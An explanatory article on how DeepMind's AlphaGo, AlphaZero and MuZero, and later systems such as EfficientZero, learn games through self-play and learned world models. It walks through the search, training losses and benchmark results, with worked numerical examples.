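# Learning an environment's rules from observation and improving by self-play without human data

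## What it means to learn a game without being told the rules

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, using a number that measures how well it has done. Its best-known successes are in games. Between 2016 and 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published four game-playing systems that needed less and less human preparation. AlphaGo learned Go partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used no such records and learned by playing against themselves, with the rules of the game built in. MuZero, the last of the four, also did without most of the built-in rules. It learned to predict what its moves would lead to and used those predictions to plan.

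The reasons for working this way are practical. Expert records cost money, and for many tasks none exist. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues added, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, that such records may limit how well a system that learns by copying them can perform. Exact rules exist for chess but not for a factory or a robot's surroundings, and Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, designed MuZero to plan without them. A system that needed neither records nor rules could in principle start learning almost any task. Whether MuZero qualifies depends on what counts as telling it the rules.

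### Noughts and crosses with the rules left out

Imagine a person who has never heard of noughts and crosses. She sits at a screen that shows nine empty cells, numbered 1 to 9 from top left to bottom right. When she picks a cell, a cross appears in it, and then a nought appears in another cell. After a few turns the screen clears and shows +1, 0 or −1, but nobody tells her that three in a row wins.

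The screen and the program behind it are her *environment*, which is what a learner acts in and receives observations from. The *rules*, or dynamics, determine which cells she may pick, how the board changes after each pick, when the episode (here, one game) ends and what score she gets. Picking a cell is an *action*. The final score is the *reward*, which she wants to be as high as possible.

Some games later she faces a board with crosses in cells 1 and 5 and noughts in cells 2 and 3. Her *policy* is the probability that she would pick each cell in this situation. The *value* of the situation is the total future reward she can expect from it, which is +1 if she plays well, since a cross in cell 9 completes the diagonal. If she can tell before touching the screen that cell 9 will bring up a +1, she has a *world model*, which is a learned predictor of what follows from an action that she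 uses in place of the true rules. She doesn't need the concept of a diagonal for this, because a reliable hunch that cell 9 wins on boards like this one is enough.

In the DeepMind systems, a neural network makes these predictions. MuZero's network represents the situation as a *hidden state*, a vector of numbers with no fixed meaning for humans. *Tree search* means looking ahead by simulating sequences of actions and comparing the predicted results. All four systems use a version called Monte Carlo tree search. If a current or past version of the learner plays the noughts on the screen, the training is called *self-play*.

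A patient person could learn noughts and crosses by rote, since nine cells with three possible contents allow at most 19,683 boards. Rote learning does not work for the games DeepMind chose. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per position in chess and 250 in Go, with games lasting roughly 80 and 150 moves. A learner of chess or Go keeps meeting boards it has never seen and has to predict what a move will do on them.

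### What DeepMind supplied to each system

Silver and colleagues first trained an AlphaGo network to imitate humans, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online Go server. It learned to predict the human's move 57% of the time. Further training by self-play produced a network that won more than 80% of its games against the first one. The finished program still took its move suggestions from the imitation network, since these worked better in the search. The researchers guessed that this was because humans consider a more varied set of promising moves. AlphaGo did not have to learn the rules from human games, because its programmers had already written them into the search.

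AlphaGo Zero started from random play and trained without human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then turned the method into AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go separately with nearly the same settings. MuZero kept AlphaZero's style of search and also learned to play 57 Atari video games.

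| System | Human games | Rules inside the search | How the position reaches the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | 48 hand-designed grids of features, some of them tactical |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | Yes | Positions of the stones, now and over recent moves |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | Yes | Positions of the pieces, plus counters for special rules |
| MuZero (2019) | No | No, except the legal moves in the actual position | Recent boards, or recent screen images in Atari |

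"Rules" in the third column means a simulator, a program that takes a board and a move and returns the next board. AlphaZero had one, and its search could call it any number of times.

### Where AlphaZero's search uses the rules, and what MuZero has instead

AlphaZero chooses a move by growing a tree from the current position, which is the root. Each time, the search follows a promising line of moves, adds a new position (a node) at the end, evaluates it with the neural network, and carries the evaluation back up the line. In training it does this 800 times per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues name three points at which this procedure depends on the rules, in an appendix that compares AlphaZero with MuZero.

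The search needs the result of each move it considers. AlphaZero gets this from a simulator, which is correct by construction. MuZero searches without a simulator and uses two parts of its network instead. The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state for the root of the search tree. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action, then predicts the next hidden state and the reward for that step. After the root, the search uses only hidden states, not boards. In the small example, AlphaZero's simulator places a cross in cell 9 and returns the resulting board, while MuZero uses a trained estimate of what that move does. MuZero's network is trained to predict rewards, values and policies, but not what the board looks like.

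Tree search also needs a list of moves to consider. AlphaZero's network spreads its probabilities over 4,672 conceivable chess moves, of which only a few dozen are legal in a typical position. Silver and colleagues therefore set the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescaled the rest at every node of the tree. MuZero does this only at the root, where it can query the real environment. Deeper in the tree, it can consider illegal moves, such as moving a bishop like a rook. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that this does no harm, because the network rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur in the games it trains on. But those games contain no illegal moves because the filter at the root excludes them, so MuZero does not learn what is legal by trying moves and having some refused.

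Finally, AlphaZero's search stops when its simulator reports that the game is over, and uses the true result in place of the network's estimate. MuZero's search has no such signal and can continue past checkmate into play that could not happen in a real game. To deal with this, MuZero's training treats finished games as absorbing states, which no further action can change, so that the network should keep predicting the same value however far the search continues past the end.

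### What MuZero still receives

The AlphaGo Zero paper contains a good test for hidden knowledge of a game in a program's design. Silver and colleagues listed as domain knowledge everything that someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. MuZero removes a significant item from that list, the simulator inside the search, but the list is still fairly long.

MuZero chooses from a fixed set of actions that people defined. In chess, eight grids describe each move to the dynamics function, which show the square the piece leaves, the square it goes to, whether that target is on the board, and whether a pawn turns into a queen, knight, bishop or rook. For shogi, the designers also included the seven types of captured piece that a player may drop back onto the board. MuZero therefore doesn't have to discover that a chess move takes a piece from one square to another,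 or that promotion exists. It also receives a list of the legal moves in the actual position at every turn.

The encoding of the board also contains knowledge of the rules. AlphaZero's input for chess included the right to castle, the number of times the position had occurred and the number of moves without progress, all of which matter only to someone who knows the rules. For MuZero, the team increased the chess history from 8 boards to 100 and said this was to predict draws correctly. Chess has a rule that ends a game in a draw after 50 moves without progress, and 50 moves by each side make 100 positions. MuZero still had to learn that long stretches without progress lead to a draw, but its input covered exactly the history it needed to learn this. A designer who didn't know the rule would be unlikely to choose that length.

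MuZero also receives a reward, which is −1, 0 or +1 at the end of a board game and the points scored in Atari. The team knew that board games have no intermediate rewards, so they switched off the prediction of them for those games. MuZero also reused AlphaZero's exploration noise, a random variation in the choice of moves. Silver and colleagues had scaled this noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game, which gives MuZero a small hint derived from the rules.

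The largest item is the environment itself. Somebody has to write a program that referees chess correctly by accepting moves, updating the board, passing the turn, ending the game and announcing the result. The program also has to run with little computation, because 1,000 of Google's specialised chips generated games for each board game, and training drew on the latest million of them. The complete rules of chess are therefore present throughout MuZero's training. MuZero interacts with them by making moves, but it cannot inspect them or use them to simulate moves in its search. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College similarly explain that the system has no access to the rules during its search, but receives the legal moves, the end of the game, the winner and any points.

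In Atari, the clearer case, the network receives the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions, each chosen from 18 possibilities, with no labels for ghosts, walls or lives. The input includes the actions because pressing a button in an Atari game doesn't always have a visible effect. Apart from the score, nearly everything MuZero learns about Ms. Pac-Man comes from pixels.

*MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), which presented the system to the public, included a chart showing human data, domain knowledge and known rules removed one after another until MuZero used none of them. This is accurate for the search below the root but, judging by the technical appendices to the 2019 paper, overstates how much the board-game system as a whole does without.

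### Three senses of "from observation"

The statement that MuZero learned chess from observation alone could mean any of three things, which differ a good deal in what they require of the learner.

A learner can observe passively, using recordings of games it did not influence. AlphaGo's imitation stage did this, but it already had the rules and used the recordings to learn which moves people choose. Learning the rules themselves this way can be hard, because recordings contain only what the players chose to do, and good players avoid events that would reveal some of the rules. For example, when competent players play noughts and crosses, every game ends in a draw. A newcomer who only watches them could sit through a thousand games without seeing three in a row, and would have no way of knowing that it wins.

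A learner that acts as well as observes can get past this, because it makes its own mistakes and sees their consequences. MuZero learns this way. At each turn it searches, picks an action, receives a new observation and a reward from the environment, and stores all of this for training. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 20 billion frames per Atari game for the main version, which is more than ten years of continuous play at the console's normal speed. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, by going back over stored episodes and repeating the search with a newer network. This somewhat resembles learning from recordings, but the recordings are of MuZero's own play.

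The third sense is reading a written description of the rules, as a person does with the leaflet in a new board game. The learner must already understand language and be able to connect a phrase like "three in a row" with marks on a grid. None of the four DeepMind systems does this.

MuZero learns by acting and observing. Describing this as learning from "observation alone" omits the millions of games it played in an environment that responded to every move according to the rules.

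The phrase "no human data" is also often taken to mean no human input. Human data means records of human play, text or judgement used in training, and AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero used none. Human input is much broader. Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as learning "without human data, guidance, or domain knowledge beyond game rules", and then listed what "beyond game rules" covered. They had supplied the exact rules, the legal moves, and a scoring convention that gives a definite result even when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. They gave the network's input the shape of the 19 × 19 board, and the training used the fact that Go stays the same game when the board is rotated or reflected. AlphaZero later had to do without this because chess has no such symmetry. They also chose a network design that had already worked well in image recognition.

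Outside games, engineers have to define more of the task themselves. DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* reports that MuZero now helps to compress YouTube videos. This doesn't require a record of expert play, but video compression has no built-in referee, set of legal moves or final score. Engineers have to decide what the system may adjust and which number to use as the measure of a good result, whereas a game's inventors have already made most of those decisions.

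## How MuZero learns a model from its own games

Engineers supply MuZero with an environment and a reward. The weights of its neural network, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, hold everything it learns about a game. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. MuZero plays games, stores them, and adjusts the weights so that the network's predictions better match what happened in those games.

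### Three networks trained as one

MuZero's network consists of three smaller ones. The representation network, h, turns recent observations into the hidden state at the root of the search:

s₀ = h(observations)

In Atari, MuZero converts 32 colour images of 96 × 96 pixels and the last 32 actions into a hidden state of 256 grids of 6 × 6 numbers. That is 9,216 numbers, compared with nearly 900,000 for the images alone. In chess, the hidden state has 256 grids of 8 × 8, far more numbers than are needed to record a chess position.

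The dynamics network, g, takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state:

(r, s′) = g(s, a)

The new hidden state has the same shape as the old one, so it can go back into g with another action. Five applications of g give a prediction five actions ahead. The prediction network, f, takes any hidden state and returns a policy and a value:

(p, v) = f(s)

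Earlier systems usually learned a representation, then a model of how it changes, and then planned with both. Schrittwieser and colleagues objected that such a system cannot adjust its representation or its model to improve planning. Models that predict every pixel also use most of their capacity on detail that may not affect any decision. MuZero therefore trains h, g and f together to predict the quantities its search uses.

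### One training step

For each turn of a game, MuZero stores the observation, the action it took and the reward u that followed. It also stores the policy π and the estimate ν of the position's value that its search produced on that turn. The search policy π gives each action the share of the search's visits that it received, and is usually better than the network's own policy p.

Suppose training picks move 40 of a stored chess game. The representation network encodes the observations up to that point as s₀, and the prediction network computes a policy and a value from it. The dynamics network then takes s₀ and the move actually played and returns s₁, and the prediction network computes another policy and value from s₁. The dynamics and prediction networks repeat this for the next four moves of the game, which the players make in turn. Schrittwieser and colleagues call the number of steps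 K and always used K = 5.

During this exercise, the network receives only the observations up to move 40 and the five moves that follow, not the later boards. From these it produces six policies and six values, plus five rewards in Atari, all of which training can compare with the stored game. The five moves must be the ones actually played, because the stored game contains no record of what would have followed other moves.

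The loss is a single number that measures how wrong these predictions were, and training changes the weights to reduce it:

loss = Σₖ [ Lʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + Lᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + Lᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖², summed over k = 0, 1, …, 5

Here k counts the steps from the chosen position.

- Lʳ compares the predicted reward r with the reward u that the environment gave. At k = 0 there is nothing to compare, since the dynamics network has not yet run, and for board games the team left this term out altogether.
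- Lᵛ compares the predicted value v with a target z, which the next part of this section works out. In board games the term is the squared difference between the two. Atari scores vary so widely that squared errors made training less stable, so there the network spreads probability over 601 possible values.
- Lᵖ compares the predicted policy p with the search policy π. It is a cross-entropy, a measure that is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical.
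- The last term adds up the squares of all the weights θ, multiplied by a small constant c. It discourages large weights, a standard precaution against fitting the stored games too closely.

Training then traces each error back through the calculations that produced it. An error in the value at step 5 passes back through five applications of g and one of h, and changes the weights of both. If the position of a rook at move 40 affects who is winning five moves later, this process pushes h to record something about the rook and g to preserve it, without a separate stage to teach the network what a rook is or how it moves.

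Each update averages over 2,048 stored positions in board games and 1,024 in Atari, and a full training run makes a million updates. Training samples positions uniformly in board games, but in Atari it more often picks those where the search's value estimate was far from the return that followed.

### The value target, with numbers

For a board game the value target is simply the final result. An Atari episode can last half an hour, and the score near its end has little to do with an action near its beginning. MuZero therefore adds up the rewards of the next n steps and uses the search's value estimate for everything after them:

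z = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿνₙ

The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that it is 0.9, that the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and that the search valued the situation after the third step at 0.5. Then

z = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.81 + 0.3645 = 1.1745

If the network had predicted a value of 0.9, its error would be 0.2745, and training would raise the prediction.

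In this target, 0.81 comes from a reward MuZero received in the game, and the other 0.3645 is an estimate from its search, which relies on the network being trained. That estimate is poor early in training. It improves because real rewards enter the targets for the situations just before them, and the improved value estimates for those situations then enter the targets for earlier ones. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues used ten steps and a discount of 0.997, so the search's estimate enters the target at about 97% of its size.

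### What the loss leaves open

Training compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with their targets. The hidden state has no target of its own and affects the loss only through these predictions, so two networks with completely different hidden states have the same prediction error if their outputs are the same. The numbers in s₀ don't have to correspond to squares and pieces, or contain enough information to reconstruct the board, although in chess s₀ is more than large enough to hold the whole position. A model trained to predict rewards and values correctly, whether or not it reproduces observations, is called *value-equivalent*.

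The loss also doesn't require two hidden states for the same position to match. The dynamics network predicts a hidden state s₁ for the position after one move, and the representation network later computes another from the actual board. These two vectors can be quite different as long as both lead to good predictions.

Training on the policy term lowers the probabilities that the network gives to illegal moves. The search at each real position can choose only among legal moves, so every illegal move has a share of zero in π, and moving probability from illegal moves to legal ones reduces the cross-entropy. For example, if π gives 0.7 to one move and 0.3 to another, while the network gives them 0.6 and 0.2 and spreads the remaining 0.2 over illegal moves, the cross-entropy is −0.7 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.2, or about 0.84. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.61, if the network moved 0.1 from the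 illegal moves to each of the two legal moves.

If the search follows an illegal move below the root, it continues from a hidden state that was never checked in training, because no stored game contains such a move.

### Fresh targets for old games

The observations and rewards in a stored game stay accurate, but its search policies go out of date because they come from the network MuZero had when it played the game. If that network was weak, training on the targets it produced teaches weak play. The original MuZero avoided most of this problem by generating an enormous number of games and training on each position only 0.1 times on average. That is possible with a fast simulator, but wasteful where experience is slow or expensive to collect.

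MuZero Reanalyze repeats the search on stored positions and uses the new result as the policy target in 80% of updates. For the value target, the estimate at the end of the reward sum comes from a recent copy of the network instead of the old search. Schrittwieser and colleagues also shortened the sum from ten rewards to five and used each position twice on average, twenty times as often as before.

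The Atari scores are human-normalised, so 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. With 200 million frames per game, MuZero Reanalyze had a median score of 731% over 57 games, against 431% for the best earlier system trained on that much data. The main version of MuZero reached 2,041%, but with a hundred times as many frames.

### Learning from two hours of play

Even 200 million frames is far more than a person needs to learn an Atari game, so researchers use a harder test called Atari 100k, which covers 26 games and allows 100,000 decisions in each, or about two hours of play. MuZero does badly on it. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a median score of 22.7% for the Reanalyze version.

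Ye and colleagues argued that rewards, values and policies do not provide enough information to learn a model from so little play. A reward is a single number, and in many games it is nearly always zero. The value targets are noisy, and the policy targets come from a search that uses the still unreliable model. Their system, EfficientZero, adds a loss term that decreases as the hidden state g predicts for the next step becomes closer in direction to the one h computes from the real screen at that step. Training treats the state from h as fixed, so the prediction moves towards it. This gives the dynamics network hundreds of numbers to match at every step, even when the score doesn't change.

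The extra term departs from MuZero's design because it constrains the hidden state. The network still doesn't have to reproduce the screen, since the target is its own encoding, which keeps changing during training.

EfficientZero also has the network predict the total reward over several steps, which is all the search needs, instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, for example, it is easy to predict that a player who doesn't move will miss the ball, but hard to predict the exact frame on which the point will be lost. A network that must predict the reward for each step makes large errors there, and these accumulate in a deep search. A third change corrects the value targets for old data, whose rewards came from an earlier, worse policy.

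Together these changes raised the median score on Atari 100k to 109.0% and the mean to 194.3%. DQN, DeepMind's Atari system from 2015, needed 500 times as much data for similar scores. Ye and colleagues found the consistency term critical in most of the image-based environments they tried.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, and changed the value targets again. EfficientZero still added up stored rewards that an outdated policy had earned. V2 can instead average the values that a new search finds using rewards predicted by the model. These estimates reflect the current policy, but Wang and colleagues derived a bound on their error that grows with the model's errors. V2 therefore uses real rewards early in training and for recent experience, and the search's average for older data.

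| System | Year | Plans with a learned model | Mean on Atari 100k | Median on Atari 100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero (Reanalyze) | 2019 | Yes | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Yes | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| BBF | 2023 | No | 224.7% | 91.7% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Yes | 242.8% | 128.6% |

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed EfficientZero V2 as the best system on this test. Two groups reported new results in 2026, both using methods that estimate values directly, without planning. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a mean of 179.9% and a median of 104.5%. That median was the highest in the paper's comparison, which did not include EfficientZero V2, but EfficientZero V2 scores higher on both measures.

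The other group, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), combined five copies of BBF in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. The average of the middle half of all scores, which a few extreme games cannot distort, rose from 84% for a single BBF to 96%. Both figures come from a setting that uses less computation than the one in which BBF does best, and the five copies took about eight times as much computation as one. Wang and colleagues did not publish this average for EfficientZero V2, so the two results can't be ranked against each other. EfficientZero V2 (2024) still has the highest mean and median of the results described here.

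It is less clear how much of that performance is due to planning. BBF has no search, but it has an additional training task, predicting future hidden states. Ye and colleagues described EfficientZero's consistency term as quite similar to an earlier version of this task. The strongest systems with and without search therefore both learn by predicting their own future hidden states, which suggests that this richer training signal accounts for a good part of the progress since MuZero.

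The averages also hide large differences between games. EfficientZero V2 scored above the human tester in 15 of the 26. In Breakout, its lead over random play was nearly 14 times the human's. In Freeway it scored zero, the same as random play, and in Private Eye it scored about 100 points against the human's 69,571. The test is also somewhat favourable because, as Feigenbaum and colleagues note, its 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory.

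Researchers have since applied the approach outside video games. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) builds on EfficientZero V2 to control humanoid bodies, using one model for many tasks. It reruns the search for every stored state used in training, whereas MuZero Reanalyze did so for 80% of updates.

### When the same action can have different results

Even with all of these changes, the dynamics network g still returns exactly one next hidden state for a given hidden state and action. This suits chess, where a move always has the same result. In backgammon, the dice can give 21 different rolls, and a good player plans a different reply to each. Because g has to represent all 21 with one hidden state, the search from that state cannot work out separate replies.

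*Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li et al., 2021) proposed a model that learns a small set of codes for the different outcomes the same action can have. The search then branches over these codes as well as the player's actions. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) extended MuZero to handle chance events, in a system called Stochastic MuZero.

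Stochastic MuZero splits each step in two. In the puzzle game 2048, the player slides all the tiles in one direction, and then a new tile appears in a random empty cell. The model first predicts an afterstate, which represents the situation after the slide but before the new tile. It then predicts a probability for each of a set of codes, and each code leads to its own next hidden state. He (2022) explains that the search draws a code according to these probabilities whenever it reaches an afterstate, so it explores likely events more often than unlikely ones. The model learns the codes from differences between what followed the same action on different occasions, without labels linking them to tiles or dice.

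Antonoglou et al. report that Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best previous results in 2048 and backgammon, and played Go as well as ordinary MuZero. According to He, it did clearly better than MuZero in the games with chance, and at least as well as earlier methods that searched with a perfect simulator of the random events.

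## How search and self-play turn the model into stronger play

MuZero's network learns its policy by copying the results of a search. This makes the network stronger only if the search finds better moves than the network would pick alone, even though the search relies on the same network for every prediction.

Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that game programmers were taught until then to make a search try every move, because a move that looks harmless can lead to a deep attack. The new method deliberately skipped moves, and it worked much better in Go. Its success depends on how it chooses which moves to skip.

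### One simulation

A search consists of many short *simulations*, 800 per move in MuZero's board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation adds one node to the tree in three stages.

During *selection*, the search starts at the root and repeatedly follows the highest-scoring action until it reaches one it has not tried. This takes little compute because the search reuses the hidden state and reward it stored when it first took each action.

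During *expansion*, the dynamics network g computes a reward and a hidden state for the untried action, and the prediction network f computes a policy and a value for that new state. The policy gives each action available there a *prior*, which is its probability before any searching. A simulation calls g and f at most once each.

In the *backup* stage, the search carries the new value back to the root and updates two numbers for every action on the path. N is the number of simulations that have taken the action, and Q is their average result. If an action had a Q of 0.4 after four visits and the fifth simulation returns 0.9, its new Q is (4 × 0.4 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.5. In Atari, the result also includes the predicted rewards along the path, with later ones discounted. In board games, the players take turns, so a value that is good for one player is bad for the other player one level up.

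### Choosing which action to explore

The score that guides selection has two parts. One is the action's average result so far, and the other is a bonus for actions that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried:

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √N_total / (1 + N(a)) × [c₁ + log((N_total + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

P(a) is the action's prior, N(a) is its visit count, and N_total is the total visit count for all actions at this node. Schrittwieser and colleagues set c₁ to 1.25 and c₂ to 19,652.

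Suppose a node has two actions and ten visits so far. Action A has a Q of 0.5, a prior of 0.2 and 6 visits. Action B has a Q of 0.4, a prior of 0.7 and 4 visits. The square root of 10 is about 3.16, and the logarithm is less than 0.001, so the square bracket is practically 1.25:

A: 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.16 / 7 × 1.25 ≈ 0.61

B: 0.4 + 0.7 × 3.16 / 5 × 1.25 ≈ 0.95

The search explores B, although A has done better so far. Each further visit to B reduces its bonus. If B's average stayed at 0.4, the search would choose B eleven times in a row and then return to A.

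An action with a very low prior may get no visits at all. In MuZero, an untried action starts with a Q of 0, so with a prior of 1% it would score only about 0.36 near the end of an 800-simulation search. Any action with an average of 0.5 would score higher. This is one reason these systems add exploration noise to the priors at the root. In AlphaGo Zero, the noise made up a quarter of each root prior, which gave every move some chance of a visit. The logarithm matters only in much longer searches. After 80,000 simulations, it would raise the square bracket from 1.25 to about 2.87 and give the priors more influence.

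The formula works only if Q is on a similar scale to the bonus, but Atari scores can run to hundreds of thousands. MuZero therefore rescales values using the lowest and highest it has found in the current tree. If these are 200 and 300, an action worth 250 counts as 0.5. Supplying the highest possible score in each game would also solve the problem, but it would add knowledge of the game.

### How the search and the network improve each other

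After the last simulation, MuZero converts the visit counts at the root into the search policy π. Visit counts are a safer measure than the average value Q, since one lucky evaluation can give an action a high Q but not many visits.

MuZero then picks its move at random, weighted by these visit counts, and a setting called the temperature determines how strongly it favours the most visited move. If A has 30 visits and B has 20, MuZero plays A 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 84% at 0.25. In Atari, training starts at 1 and ends at 0.25, so MuZero experiments less as it improves. AlphaGo Zero chose each of its first 30 moves in a game with probability proportional to visits, then always played the most visited move.

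Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's search as a "policy improvement operator", meaning that it takes the network's policy and returns a better one. Training moves the network towards that better policy, so the next search starts from better priors and values and produces an even stronger policy with the same number of simulations. Repeating this cycle is a form of *policy iteration*, a classic method that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and improving it.

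The loop also needs information from outside the network, which it gets from the results of real games. At first, both sides move almost at random, but one of them still wins. From these results, the network first learns to evaluate positions near the end of a game, where the outcome is easiest to predict. A search from a slightly earlier position can then find moves that lead to positions the network rates highly. Once the network has learned to suggest these moves immediately, the search can use its simulations to look further ahead, and the improvement spreads back towards the opening.

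Even after 40 days of training, the larger version of AlphaGo Zero played Go far better with search than without it. Silver and colleagues compared the two using Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The network alone reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that defeated the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185.

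The systems differ in when a newly trained network starts generating the self-play games. AlphaGo Zero generated games in batches of 25,000, and a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games to replace the best one so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with its latest network. MuZero also had no such test and updated the network it used for self-play every 1,000 training steps.

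### What an equal opponent adds

In the board games, the same network and search choose the moves for both sides. The learner therefore always has an opponent of about its own strength, which improves whenever the learner does.

Self-play keeps the results informative because the two sides are equally strong, so the result depends on how well each of them plays. Against a fixed beginner, the learner would soon win every game. The value target would then be +1 for all of its positions, and the results would no longer help to tell good moves from bad ones. Against a grandmaster, the results would be uninformative at first because the learner would lose every game.

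After 3 hours of its three-day training run, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours its play involved territory, influence and the survival of groups of stones, and after 70 hours it played balanced games with several battles at once. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

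To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was stronger at first, but the self-play system was beating it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, with 54% correct against 49% for the self-play network. Predicting experts' moves and winning are evidently different skills, and training on game results develops the ability to win. Earlier research had suggested that self-play might make a system oscillate or forget what it had learned, but neither happened in this run.

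On Atari, MuZero uses the loop of searching, playing and training on the results, but without self-play, because the games have one player. In Pong, for example, the opponent is part of the game's program and never improves. MuZero's experience still changes as it gets better, because a stronger player survives longer and reaches later parts of the game.

In a single-player game, no opponent adjusts the difficulty, and the game may be so hard at the start that MuZero never scores. MuZero finished training on Montezuma's Revenge with 0 points, while the human tester scored 4,753. The player has to carry out a long series of actions correctly before the game awards any points. If MuZero never receives a reward, it doesn't learn to predict one, so its search has no predicted rewards to guide its choice of actions.

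### The results and what they cost

In its best-known result, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero had trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. Both programs had two hours of thinking time per game, as in the match against Lee. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 TPUs, Google's AI chips, and its opponent ran on 48. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself over 40 days, then won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that used similar methods but had also learned from human games.

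In its first chess result, from 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and losing none. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, critics objected to the playing conditions, and AlphaZero may have had a hardware advantage. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger match under conditions closer to those of computer chess tournaments. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, instead of the earlier match's fixed minute per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the championship it had won in 2016.

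AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. The many draws kept its score to 57% of the points, which is still a clear margin. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, so a network that picks out good moves can make up for a great deal of calculation. AlphaZero also won 91% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion. In Go, it won 61% against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, which was weaker than the one trained for 40 days.

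MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with both programs using 800 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues found the Go result notable because MuZero used a smaller network for each node of its search tree, with 16 blocks of layers instead of AlphaZero's 20. They suggested that MuZero might be reusing earlier computation, since each hidden state builds on the one before.

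MuZero's median score on the 57 Atari games was 2,041%, slightly above the 1,921% of R2D2, the best earlier system, which needed almost twice as many frames. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 games and scored above the human level in 51. The median doesn't reflect its poor results in the other six. MuZero scored at or near zero in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture, did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris, and reached 22% of the human level in Private Eye.

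| System | Simulations per move in training | Chips playing the training games | Chips updating the network | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 1,600 | – | 64 graphics processors | 3 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 800 | 5,000 TPUs | 16 TPUs | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 800 | 5,000 TPUs | 16 TPUs | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 800 | 5,000 TPUs | 16 TPUs | 13 days |
| MuZero, each board game | 800 | 1,000 TPUs | 16 TPUs | 1 million updates |
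| MuZero, each Atari game | 50 | 32 TPUs | 8 TPUs | 12 hours |

The chip counts are not directly comparable because the chips are of different generations. AlphaZero, for example, played its training games on first-generation TPUs, while MuZero used third-generation ones. The table still shows that most of the computing went into playing. Each move in a training game yields one training example and requires a full search, with hundreds of calls to the network. A single chip would have needed about five years to play the games from AlphaZero's nine hours of chess training, and about 178 years for those from its 13 days of Go. Once trained, AlphaZero needed only four TPUs for its matches.

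### How much the search contributes

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the contribution of search in Ms. Pac-Man. They replaced MuZero's training objective with that of Q-learning, a standard method in which a network learns the value of each action directly from rewards and its own later estimates. This version did not search during training or play. With the same network size and amount of training, it matched R2D2's final score, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a far lower score. The researchers' explanation is that search gives the network better targets than Q-learning's noisy and biased ones. The experiment covers only one game, and it doesn't completely isolate the effect of search because it also changes the training objective.

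A second experiment on Ms. Pac-Man varied the number of simulations per move in training but tested every network with 50. More simulations led to faster learning and higher scores. MuZero still learned to play well with only six simulations per move, too few to try all eight possible actions.

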